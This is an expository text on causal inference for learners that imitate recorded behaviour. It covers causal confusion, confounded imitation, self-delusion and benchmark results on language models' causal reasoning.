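Keeping the steps of each attempt together can also help. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the data has good coverage and values under every policy are weighted sums of known features. They prove that a record of whole sequences is then enough to find a nearly optimal policy, and that the amount of data needed does not depend on the number of situations. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends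 the result to judging a given policy. In the building, whole sequences would show how each visit through the door ended, so the passive learner could count the payouts just as the acting learner does. Anyone who keeps a log for later learners should therefore store whole sequences rather than single steps.

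## Imitating a demonstrator who knows more than the learner

A passive learner can start to act by predicting what the demonstrator would do and then doing it, without estimating what any action achieves. In the standard version, behaviour cloning, engineers train a network on recorded pairs of situations and actions, and the system then takes the action the network predicts.

Imitation can fail in two ways that are easy to mix up. In causal confusion, the learner responds to the wrong features of the situation because it has misidentified what caused the demonstrator's actions. In self-delusion, the learner may predict the demonstrator well, but it treats its own actions as if the demonstrator had chosen them, and so as evidence of what the demonstrator knew.

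### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it matches the recorded driver closely but drives badly on the road.

Suppose the record covers 1,000 moments, and the driver brakes for pedestrians five times, for 20 moments each time. At each moment, the light shows whether the driver was braking the moment before. The rule "brake if the light is on" matches the driver's choice at 990 moments. It is wrong only at the first moment of each stop and the first moment after it. But a car that followed this rule would never brake, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

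One test is to cover the dashboard and train the same network again. In the example, the new network drives well, although it has less information. A more direct test is to switch the light on and off and watch the driver. In the record, the driver is braking in 95% of the moments when the light is on. If someone switched the light on at random, the driver would brake in only 10% of those moments, the same rate as in the whole record.

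On five occasions in the record, the driver starts to brake for a pedestrian while the light is off, which is enough to show that the pedestrian, not the light, causes the braking. But a pedestrian is harder to recognise than a light, so a network that misjudges pedestrians in more than ten of the 1,000 moments gets a better training score by relying on the light. Trained networks can therefore suffer from causal confusion even when the data are sufficient to identify the true cause.

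De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the error in five simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. Networks given this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or failed completely. In the video game Pong, the extra input improved predictions of the demonstrator's moves in unseen recordings but lowered the score in play. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driver's actions better than one that did not, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

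Good predictions on held-out recordings therefore can't rule out causal confusion. The recordings all come from the demonstrator, whose braking always precedes the light. Once the learner is driving, its own actions determine what it sees next, and the association no longer holds.

The remedy in the 2019 paper is to train one network that can work with any subset of the input features, then search for the subset that contains the features the demonstrator actually acted on. The search requires information beyond the recorded demonstrations, which the learner gets either by running the candidate policies and comparing their total scores or by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where the candidates disagree. In two of the tasks, tens of trial runs were enough. In the Atari games, running the policies worked but asking the demonstrator did not.

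Other fixes replace trials with prior knowledge or some control over the system. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs only recordings, but it assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues use the fact that engineers can usually choose a system's starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the demonstrator. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

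### When a copy can match the demonstrator

A brake light misleads the copy even though the demonstrator's real reason, the pedestrian, is visible. In other cases, the copy can't observe the reason. In the first clinic, doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, and 64.5% of their patients recover. A copy that observes severity can match those treatment rates and get the same recovery rate. Without severity, a copy can learn only that doctors treat half of all patients, and if it treats a random half, 62.5% will recover.

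The loss can be much larger. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) describes drone footage of motorway traffic that shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the demonstrator can see. In the paper's artificial version, each variable has two values, and the right action depends on whether the traffic situation and the tail light match. The demonstrator always acts correctly, but the footage shows each action being taken half the time in both traffic situations. A learner that copies those frequencies perfectly is therefore choosing at random, and it succeeds half the time.

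Their π-backdoor criterion determines from a causal graph whether copying can work. Let X be the action, Y the outcome and Z a set of variables that the learner can observe before it acts. Z satisfies the criterion if

Y is independent of X given Z, in the graph with every arrow out of X removed.

Removing those arrows removes the action's own effect, so any remaining association between X and Y can only come from something that influenced both. Holding Z fixed must eliminate that association. If such a set exists, a learner that copies how often the demonstrator took each action given Z, written P(x | z), will get the same distribution of outcomes as the demonstrator. If no such set exists, no policy based on the record can guarantee a match in every world that fits the graph.

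In the motorway example, the footage omits the tail light, which influences both the driver's action and the outcome, so no set of observed variables satisfies the criterion. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the outcome, the traffic situation alone would be enough. The learner would not reproduce each of the driver's choices, but its results would be as good as the driver's on average. When the learner sees everything the demonstrator used, ordinary behaviour cloning satisfies the criterion.

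A learner can match a demonstrator without knowing what the actions do. Suppose the clinic's files record severity and treatment but not recovery. The effect of treatment is then unidentifiable, because the files would be the same whether treatment helped or harmed. A copy that treats 90% of severe and 10% of mild cases, as the doctors did, will still match their recovery rate, whatever it is. The files also don't need to cover every action for every kind of patient. If the doctors never treated mild cases, the copy wouldn't either, so it wouldn't matter that the files have no data on how those patients respond to treatment.

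However, the copy inherits the demonstrator's mistakes. Treating everyone in the clinic would raise the recovery rate to 70%, but the learner can't discover this from files that don't record outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues show that, conversely, a learner may know the effect of every action and still be unable to match a demonstrator who has private information. For example, someone who knows only that a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes can't do as well as someone who knows which box it is in.

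Giving the learner more information can also turn a good imitation into a bad one, even when the network makes no error. In another motorway test, the learner sees whether a car in the left lane brakes. That car reacts to the same tail light as the demonstrator, but also to the weather, which the learner can't see and which affects the outcome. The demonstrator's action is unrelated to the weather, so a learner that responds to the left-hand car will behave differently in different weather and get different outcomes from the demonstrator. The gap between the learner's and the demonstrator's outcome distributions was 0.0018 when the learner ignored that car, as the criterion requires, and 0.2937 when it used everything it could see.

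The copy can sometimes match the doctors' results using the recovery rates, even when the graph alone rules out a match. Suppose the copy, which can't see severity, learns from the coin-toss trial that 70% of patients recover with treatment and 55% without. It can match the doctors' 64.5% by treating a random 63.3% of patients, since 0.633 × 0.70 + 0.367 × 0.55 ≈ 0.645. Treating everyone would be better, but the same calculation is useful when the final outcome is unrecorded. In that case, Zhang and colleagues look for a recorded intermediate result through which the action has its entire effect on the outcome, then choose a policy that produces that result as often as the demonstrator did.

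### Old history as an instrument

Some disturbances change the recorded action without the demonstrator's knowledge. Suppose an airline's pricing manager means to raise this week's fare by 50 cents for every euro last week's fare was above normal. Fuel costs, which the manager doesn't see, feed into fares automatically, and each surge lasts two weeks. A €1 surge adds €1 to each week's fare, so this week's fare is €1.50 above normal, of which the manager intended only 50 cents. If last week's fare was €1 high for a reason that no longer applies, this week's is 50 cents high. When both sources of variation are equally large, a clone learns to add €1 for every euro, twice what the manager intends.

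Fares from before the surge can correct this, because they help predict last week's fare but carry no information about the surge. When the learner predicts from them that last week's fare was €1 high, this week's fare will be 50 cents high on average, which is the manager's rule. The old fares are an instrument, like the duty roster in the clinic.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, develop this idea for a learner that has only a fixed record. They look for a policy π that satisfies

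E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Here aₜ is the recorded action, hₜ is the history up to the current state, and hₜ₋ₖ is the history up to k steps earlier, before the current disturbance began. The equation requires the policy's errors to average to zero for every possible older history hₜ₋ₖ. The paper's method, DML-IL, first learns to generate plausible recent histories from older ones, then trains the policy on the generated histories, which do not contain the actual disturbance.

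The policy uses the whole history because the demonstrator may have information that the record lacks. Airline managers, for example, know about holidays and special events, which past fares may reflect. The learner can't recover that information exactly, so the method aims for the best guess at the manager's intention.

The researchers tested DML-IL on simulated ticket pricing with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. It came closest to the demonstrator, while ordinary clones earned little more than a random policy. DML-IL also did best in three simulated robot tasks, where the demonstrator knew a changing target speed that was missing from the record. Its advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer. In the pricing task, once they lasted 20 steps, the old history contained so little information about current demand that DML-IL did about as well as a method that ignored the manager's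 private information.

DML-IL assumes that the disturbance is added to the intended action and that k, or an upper limit on it, is known. Shao and colleagues warn that the first assumption typically fails in healthcare and that the second generally can't be verified from the data.

*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution to the problem of choosing k. For each candidate past state, the method fits a policy using that state as the instrument, then tests whether the unexplained part of the action is independent of that state. If it isn't, the state is not a valid instrument. With enough demonstrations, the test picked a valid instrument more than 80% of the time in a moon-landing game and about 90% of the time in two robot tasks. The test can't work in linear systems where all the noise follows a bell curve,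 because valid and invalid candidates both pass. The offline version of the method, which learns only from recorded data, also outperformed ordinary cloning and two earlier instrument-based methods.

### A compass in the wind

Small errors add up in long tasks, even if the learner uses the right features. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) studied this in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* with a simulated four-legged "ant" and a humanoid robot that must find their way through mazes. The ant's demonstrator can sense which way its body faces, but the learner receives a compass reading that the wind distorts. During the demonstrations, the reading is associated with the demonstrator's turns, but the association changes when the wind does. The humanoid has a similar problem with a vibration sensor and earth tremors.

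The causal methods in the study exclude the misleading sensor and use the position, joint angles and other measurements that the causal graph permits. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 to the demonstrator's steps and 0 to the learner's own, then trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible. Causal IQ-Learn infers what the demonstrator's behaviour implies about the value of each action. Both are existing methods with different inputs. The table shows how often each system reached the goal when the wind or tremors differed from those in the demonstrations:

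| Task | Demonstrator | Ordinary cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn that used every sensor succeeded in at most 2.4% of attempts on any task. The results for the humanoid in the large maze come from only 100 attempts per learner, so the small differences there mean little.

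Only the two cloning methods are passive. Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn learn partly from their own attempts, over two million steps in the simulator. In the larger ant maze, the causal clone typically followed the demonstrator's path at first, then drifted off it and could not recover, because the demonstrations contained no examples of how to get back.

When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the three kinds of learner that practised in the simulator earned about as much reward with the compass as without it, so nobody could have detected the problem from their training results. Leaving out the compass can also lower performance when its readings are mostly accurate. With the compass distortion reduced to 15% of its usual strength, one method succeeded in 80.5% of attempts at the medium ant maze with the compass and 76.6% without it.

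The researchers had to supply the causal graph, and a wrong graph could lead the method to keep a misleading sensor. They also assumed that hidden influences reach back only a few steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. These assumptions let them work out the permitted features for a short window and reuse them, which took seconds, compared with about four hours for a full 2,000-step task. The ant task doesn't strictly meet the conditions for exact imitation because the demonstrator's true heading is hidden and affects the outcome, so the learners only approximate the demonstrator.

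### The prize and the frog

Self-delusion can occur even if a learner has a perfect model of the demonstrator. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the box containing it. The learner has watched many rounds but is never told where the prize is.

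Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the opened box. When the learner sees the demonstrator open box 1, it can work out where the prize is:

P(θ=1 | a=1) = P(a=1 | θ=1) · P(θ=1) / P(a=1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1

The chance of a prize is then

P(prize | a=1) = 1 × P(θ=1 | a=1) + 0 × P(θ=2 | a=1) = 1

This is correct, because the demonstrator would not have opened box 1 unless the prize were there.

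When the learner has to choose, its model predicts that the demonstrator would open each box half the time, so the learner picks box 1 at random. If it feeds this choice back into the same model, the calculation above applies again, and the model predicts the prize with certainty. The model would make the same prediction if the learner had picked box 2.

The learner's choice doesn't depend on θ, so it should treat the choice as an intervention. That leaves its belief about the boxes unchanged:

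P(θ=1 | do(a=1)) = P(θ=1) = ½

P(prize | do(a=1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The learner's mistake is in what it believes after making the random choice. The choice itself was as good as anyone could make without the demonstrator's information. In the brake-light case, by contrast, the copy chooses badly because it is wrong about the demonstrator's reasons.

The correct calculation depends on the causal order. If a magician always put the prize in whichever box the player opened, the learner would observe the same frequencies, but certainty would be justified because the player's choice would determine where the prize was.

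### Acting again and again

A false belief does more harm when the learner has further choices to make. The correct rule for a sequence is to draw the next action from

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁), …, do(aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ)

where the a's are the learner's own past actions and the o's are what it observed after them. If the hidden fact θ stays the same throughout, the learner's belief about it is

P(θ | do(a₁), …, do(aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) · P(o₁ | θ, a₁) · … · P(oₜ | θ, aₜ)

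The update treats each result as evidence, given the action that led to it, but leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would have taken that action. The deluded learner multiplies that probability in at every step.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a learner starts out considering all five equally likely to be the best, then tries machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the learner should lower its belief that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the learner treats its own choice as the demonstrator's, it also counts the choice as evidence, because the demonstrator is six times as likely to play machine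 3 if it is the best. This outweighs the loss, and the learner's belief rises to 33%.

In the report's three sample runs of 20 rounds each, learners that conditioned on their own actions mostly repeated earlier choices, and two of the three settled on a wrong machine. All three learners that treated their actions as interventions tried several machines and mostly played the best one by the end.

The correct rule is a form of Thompson sampling, the method from the casino simulations. The learner draws a possible value of θ according to its current belief, then does what the demonstrator would do if that value were true. Its uncertainty makes it try different options, and the results gradually correct its belief. Under broad conditions, its policy converges on the demonstrator's, so it would eventually play the best slot machine only 60% of the time, as the demonstrator does.

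The same error can occur when a system conditions on a high score or a desired final state and picks the action that usually accompanies it. The model treats the goal as something that has already happened and infers that circumstances must be favourable, even though choosing a goal provides no evidence about the world.

The problem arises in language models because their own output becomes part of their input. People who wrote about a restaurant's menu usually knew what was on it, so their sentences are evidence about the menu, but a sentence the model has just generated is not. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says the restaurant serves cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it serves tacos, then says cheeseburgers again when asked. They also warn that retraining a model on large amounts of its own text would reinforce its errors.

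### Why a record is not enough

The report proposes two training signals. In factual teaching, the learner predicts what it will observe and is corrected by what actually happens. In counterfactual teaching, the learner predicts the demonstrator's next action and then acts itself. The demonstrator, who knows θ, then reveals the right action, and training adjusts the learner's prediction towards it. The learner's own action stays in its memory, and the interaction continues from there.

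This teaches the learner to treat its actions as interventions. It chooses its actions in training without knowing θ, so they contain no extra information about θ, and it learns not to treat them as evidence.

A record can supply the factual signals but not the counterfactual ones. Suppose a recorded demonstrator opened box 1 and found the prize, but the learner chooses box 2. The record doesn't show what would have happened next. The learner could look at a round in which the demonstrator opened box 2, but in that round the prize was in box 2. It will never find a round in which the demonstrator opened a box with a frog in it. The record would look the same if both boxes always contained prizes, in which case either choice would succeed. The learner can't tell these worlds apart with more data, so it needs an assumption about what the demonstrator knew.

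DAgger, an older method, also has a demonstrator say what to do in situations the learner has reached. It is meant to correct a learner that has drifted into unfamiliar situations, so it becomes less useful as the learner's predictions improve. In Ortega and colleagues' setting, even a learner that predicts recorded behaviour perfectly needs a demonstrator available to answer queries.

Their report left open the problem of learning from a record alone. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) identifies some settings in which the record determines the correct policy. Its method learns a model of the hidden variable from the demonstrations and uses that model to treat the learner's actions as interventions. The method found the correct policy in a slot-machine problem and in several tasks with sequences of decisions.

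The same paper shows that hidden information harms ordinary cloning more when the demonstrator is almost fully predictable or when the results of actions are very random. The slot machine example suggests why. If the demonstrator played the best machine 96% of the time and each of the others 1%, playing machine 3 once and losing would raise a deluded learner's belief that it is the best machine from 20% to 89%. Random results add to the harm because each one does less to correct the false belief.

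### When self-delusion disappears

If the learner can see everything relevant that the demonstrator knew, its own actions no longer mislead it. With a label on each box, the learner already knows where the prize is, and opening a box can't change its mind. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it then give the same prediction:

P(prize | θ, a) = P(prize | θ, do(a))

The two predictions will also be close if the learner's observations reveal most of the hidden information, as Ortega and colleagues expect in many practical tasks. For example, a robot's camera may clearly show which task it is supposed to do. A chatbot with the day's menu in its instructions has much better evidence about the food than its own earlier statements. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the learner cannot collect better ones.

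## Tests of models and people that learned by watching

For most of their training, language models are passive learners that predict text people wrote. Judea Pearl argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that systems fitted to data cannot get beyond association. In his view, a more sophisticated training objective does not help if the system makes no reference to "the world outside the data".

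Five years later, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) reported that language models could generate correct causal arguments with high probability, and that algorithms based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed earlier ones. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) offered the sceptical explanation that the models recite causal facts from their training text. For example, a model can get the fact that altitude lowers temperature from an encyclopaedia, without having to work it out as a scientist can, by combining measurements from many places with some assumptions.

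One of their examples starts from the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, a fair coin flip decides whether a country is rich. A rich country then has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates. Other countries have neither. So 25% of all countries have many laureates, compared with 50% of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Country statistics alone can't show whether making every country eat a lot of chocolate would raise the share with many laureates to 50% or leave it at 25%. Someone who reads that wealth explains both chocolate consumption and laureates knows it would stay at 25%.

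A language model can give that answer just by associating the question with the sentence that usually answers it. Zečević and colleagues call this a possible loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. Causal conclusions need causal assumptions, but text can contain those assumptions.

"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when its training text contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training error. Proving this would require tracing the facts through the training data, which the paper describes as close to infeasible, so it tests how well models answer instead. One set of 20 questions gave chains such as "A causes B and B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got them all right. Both figures are hard to interpret, because answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%, and GPT-4's training data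 may have included the questions, which were already public.

Another set included causal chains of invented things such as "quabs" and "blaongs". After seeing worked examples, GPT-4 answered all 15 questions in this set correctly. Because these things are invented, the model can't have recited facts about them, although it may have learned the pattern of argument from text.

Pearl partly changed his mind. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether the new models had altered his assessment. Pearl replied, as quoted in the blog post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, that he had to reconsider his proof. He had overlooked that a model's training text might already state what causes what.

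*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) still defends the older argument, concluding from Pearl's hierarchy that a language model trained only on passive, association-level text cannot truly reason about interventions. But passive text can also report interventions. As Lampinen and colleagues reply, experimental data remain interventional for someone who only reads the paper. The open question is whether a passive learner can go beyond the reported facts and handle a causal system that no record describes.

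### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues controlled everything their learner had seen. In their main task, five variables, A to E, form a new causal graph in every episode, with new effect sizes and noise levels. The player gets five experiments. Each sets one variable to 4 or −4 and shows the values of all five before and after. The player must then make one named variable as large as possible.

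A programmed expert played the training episodes. It experimented on every variable in order from a random starting point, then used the results to choose the best intervention. The learner was a behaviour clone and never played during training.

The researchers trained the learner on data from 1,277 different graph structures, leaving out every structure in which D influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The learner had to discover this from its own five experiments and then act on it, and it earned close to the highest possible reward.

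A learner could do fairly well on this task by following simple rules, so the researchers compared the learner's choices with those of four such rules. The value rule repeats whichever experiment gave the target its highest value. The change rule picks the experiment that moved the target most, and reverses it if the target fell. The other two rules use only the correlation between the target and each variable, and one of them holds the remaining variables fixed.

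The rules based on experiments can fail because the environment shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size. Suppose each unit of B adds 2 to E and each unit of A adds 0.5, with no noise. Setting B to −4 would lower E to −8, which the player would see as −1.6. Setting A to 4 would raise E to 2. Both rules would therefore choose A, although setting B to 4 would raise E to 8. The learner chose the best action significantly more often than any of the four rules did, on both familiar and new graphs. When the researchers removed the shrinking, the simple rules came closer.

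The learner succeeded only because it could intervene at test time. The researchers trained and tested versions that could neither experiment nor watch before choosing, and versions that could only watch the undisturbed system. Both did much worse, though the versions that watched did better than those that didn't. The recorded episodes had taught the learner a procedure for finding causes, but it learned the facts about each new graph from its own experiments.

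The expert in this task had no private information. It explored in a fixed order and then relied on results that the learner could also see. This avoids the self-delusion that can arise when a learner imitates a better-informed demonstrator.

In a harder version, only five of the ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which five. The learner experimented once on each relevant variable and on no others, even when the cue showed a combination it had never seen in training. It had therefore learned to adapt its experiments to the cue rather than repeat a fixed list.

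### What explanations add

The second task from Lampinen and colleagues uses images of objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the player gets a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature. In three practice trials, the player can use a magic wand to change one feature of an object, then pick up an object and see whether that earns a reward. In the final trial, the player has no wand and must choose among several objects, each unique in a different feature.

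The passive learner mastered this task and could handle new combinations of features. It could also handle a harder arrangement, in which changing one object makes a different object the unique one. This arrangement applied to at most two of the three features during training, but to all three in the test.

The training records included short explanations, for example that the hidden feature was shape and that the chosen object was uniquely square. The learner had to predict these explanations as well as the expert's actions. Without the explanations, it learned the task less readily.

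In another experiment, the rewarded object in the training data always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Learners that had predicted explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had predicted explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations resolved an ambiguity that more data of the same kind would not have resolved. Because they did this by directing the learner towards one feature, a mistaken explanation would presumably have misdirected it just as effectively.

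The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. They described the objects in words and put four complete example games in the prompt. In those games, only two of the three features ever determined the reward. Chinchilla then played a game in which the third feature determined the reward. It could usually identify the right object, but only if the examples contained explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

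This is evidence that a model trained only passively can apply a strategy for experimenting to a case its examples did not cover. However, Chinchilla had considerable help. It chose from a short list of options at each step, and the researchers tried ten sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar features. It also mattered that the expert in the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in the same order. Chinchilla drew the right conclusion from the results, but it followed a demonstrated plan rather than inventing one.

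### Variety in the training data

The five-variable learner did much worse when trained on fewer graph structures. With 428 structures instead of 1,277, it could still handle some new graphs, but with 195 it did poorly, and its performance on new graphs showed signs of declining as training went on. Each structure could appear with endlessly many effect sizes, so the learner had plenty of examples but too little variety in structure.

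Later work suggests that varied training data also helps models reason about counterfactuals. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) tested whether language models could use examples in their input to work out what an outcome would have been if its cause had been different. They could, and the main factors included the diversity of the pre-training data, the depth of the network and its attention mechanism, which lets it relate different parts of the input.

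*CausalNTP* (2026) examines when next-word prediction leads a model to rely on a variable's direct causes and ignore variables that are merely associated with it. Presenting the variables in causal order during training was not enough, because performance suffered whenever the order in use differed from the order in training. Including counterfactual examples for every kind of variable (causes, effects and unrelated ones) mattered most. *CausalNTP* concludes that if the data contain all of these, ordinary next-word training is guaranteed to make the model attend to the direct causes. Ordinary text probably lacks some of these examples, since people seldom write about changes that made no difference.

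### When observations and experiments disagree

A passive learner may have both ordinary observations and experimental results about the same system, and the two can support opposite conclusions. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied this with small transformers, the kind of network used in language models. The main ones had 25.7 million parameters. Each test world had 5 to 12 variables, with a hidden confounder that made X and Y negatively correlated even though raising X raised Y.

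The network received a few records from a world and predicted Y for five values of X, each set by intervention. Xun fitted a line through the five predictions. A clearly rising line counted as correct, a clearly falling one as reversed and anything in between as flat. The table shows the results for three networks, each trained and tested with its own kind of record, in the same 50 worlds:

| Records supplied | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
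|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are about as many as chance would produce. The experimental records are noisy, so even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong in about 9% of worlds under this scoring method.

The reversals in the first row are unsurprising, given the hidden confounder. The middle row shows a failure of the trained network, which often followed the correlation even though it had experimental evidence about the effect in question.

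Removing the observations from the input helped, but doubling the number of experiments did not. In a smaller test without observations, the same network got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds with no further training. It had learned to use experimental results but often failed to do so when observations were also present. In a comparison across 37 worlds, it was correct in 31 when the input included one observation, 22 with two and 17 with four.

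Xun also varied the share of training questions about interventions, from none to all, while supplying only observations as evidence. A larger share made the network predict bigger effects but did not make it better at predicting their direction. Xun attributes this to how few pairs of variables are confounded in these worlds. Correlation gives the right answer for most pairs, so a network that relies on it will usually do well in training.

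The results were weaker at a larger scale. With 0.93 billion parameters, the network trained on both kinds of record reversed the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer, and the network trained only on experiments reversed it in 3 of 50. But the experiments-only network was correct in only 14 worlds. In the other 33 its line was flat, so it avoided the error mainly by predicting almost no effect. Xun could not determine whether the training method or the amount of training was responsible.

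A more serious limitation is that the true effect was positive in all 50 worlds and throughout training. When Xun tested the networks on textbook causal graphs with both positive and negative effects, those trained on experimental records predicted a positive effect in 96.3% of cases where the true effect was negative. Some of the 41 correct answers may therefore reflect a tendency to predict positive effects.

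Xun retrained the networks in worlds where the direction of the effect was random. The network given only experimental records now learned to infer the direction, and its predicted slopes averaged 74% of the true ones in worlds like those it had trained on. On the textbook graphs, it was still biased towards predicting positive effects. The network given both experimental and observational records now predicted almost no effect on average. A passive network can thus learn the direction of an effect from experimental records, but what it learns may not carry over to unfamiliar systems, and misleading observations can override it.

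### How current language models do

Outside researchers can't control what the leading language models are trained on, so their tests show what these models can do but not how they learned it. The most detailed recent results come from *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which gave twelve models tables of simulated data, along with invented stories describing how the setting behind the data works. The models could write and run code to analyse the tables, but they could not carry out experiments.

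In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but soil permeability, which nobody records, affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. A model might have to estimate the effect of irrigation, name the variables it should not adjust for, or recognise that the available information does not determine the answer.

Every model could recover the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in recognising which effects were identifiable. The table gives each model's pass rate on the tasks that Leban and colleagues marked simply right or wrong, including those where the right response was to decline to answer:

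| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |

Safety filters blocked some of Claude Fable 5.1's answers on the realistic exam, which lowered its score. For the hard exam, the researchers excluded stories that had triggered the filters.

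The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because the story contained an instrument. Instruments such as the irrigation subsidy and the clinic's duty roster can yield an average effect for everyone only with further assumptions about how people respond to them. Even models that answered nearly all the identifiable questions correctly also answered about half of the unidentifiable ones, when they should have declined.

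The models were also overconfident about their numerical estimates. Their 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the range was too narrow.

Other tests show a similar gap between recognising causes and working out what a change would do. In *METER* (2026), which uses questions about causes described in a passage of text, Gemini 3 Pro identified 93.5% of causal relations correctly, close to the human average of 95.8%. On counterfactual questions, people averaged 91.0%, while the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-Thinking scored 72.5%. On the easier task of identifying causal relations, a model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 32 billion.

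*CCRV-Bench* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that interpret images. They were fairly reliable at identifying causal structure visible in a picture, but less so at predicting the result of a specified intervention. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) poses open-ended questions that require following the consequences of a change through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, and models generally scored higher on scientific and technical scenarios than on others.

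Low scores can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes results on CounterBench Alpha, a set of yes-or-no counterfactual questions. All the GPT models tested, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48% and 53%, where guessing would get 50%. A random forest, a standard statistical classifier, scored 79% after training on such questions. A high score on this test therefore probably does not require causal reasoning, and it is unclear how far the low scores are evidence that the GPT models lack it.

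### Models that have also learned by acting

Even clear scores from the leading models would be poor evidence about passive learning, because these models have usually also learned by acting. After training a model on human text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or takes actions and is rewarded for the ones that succeed. Lampinen and colleagues expect this stage to produce more robust causal strategies than passive training alone.

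Comparisons between models rarely isolate the effect of training in reasoning. On *METER*'s counterfactual questions, Qwen3-Next-Thinking scored about six percentage points higher than Qwen3-Next-Instruct, a related model without the same training. The difference could come from that training, from Qwen3-Next-Thinking's longer reasoning before it answers, or from both.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with agents that had learned a new game by playing it. The agents won about 79% of games and the language models about 11%. But the agents also received the exact state of the game, while the language models had to track it from text, so the result can't show how much of the gap was due to learning by acting.

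In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) test more directly what acting can add. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, reasoning that its training text had already given it expectations about how real variables affect one another. They then trained it to choose experiments on simulated systems. The causal graph was known, and the task was to measure how strongly and in what way each variable responded to its causes.

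On systems of 30 variables, the average prediction error was 1.95 with experiments chosen by the trained model, compared with 5.80 with experiments chosen at random. On a smaller system, the model learned without being told to run 99.8% of its experiments on the direct causes of colliders, which are the best targets according to theory.

The comparison somewhat favored the trained model. At each step, the method ran four candidate experiments in the simulator but kept and counted only the most informative one. A real laboratory would have had to run and count all four. Still, the model improved its strategy using the results of its own choices, whereas the passive learners in the five-variable task had an expert's strategy to copy.

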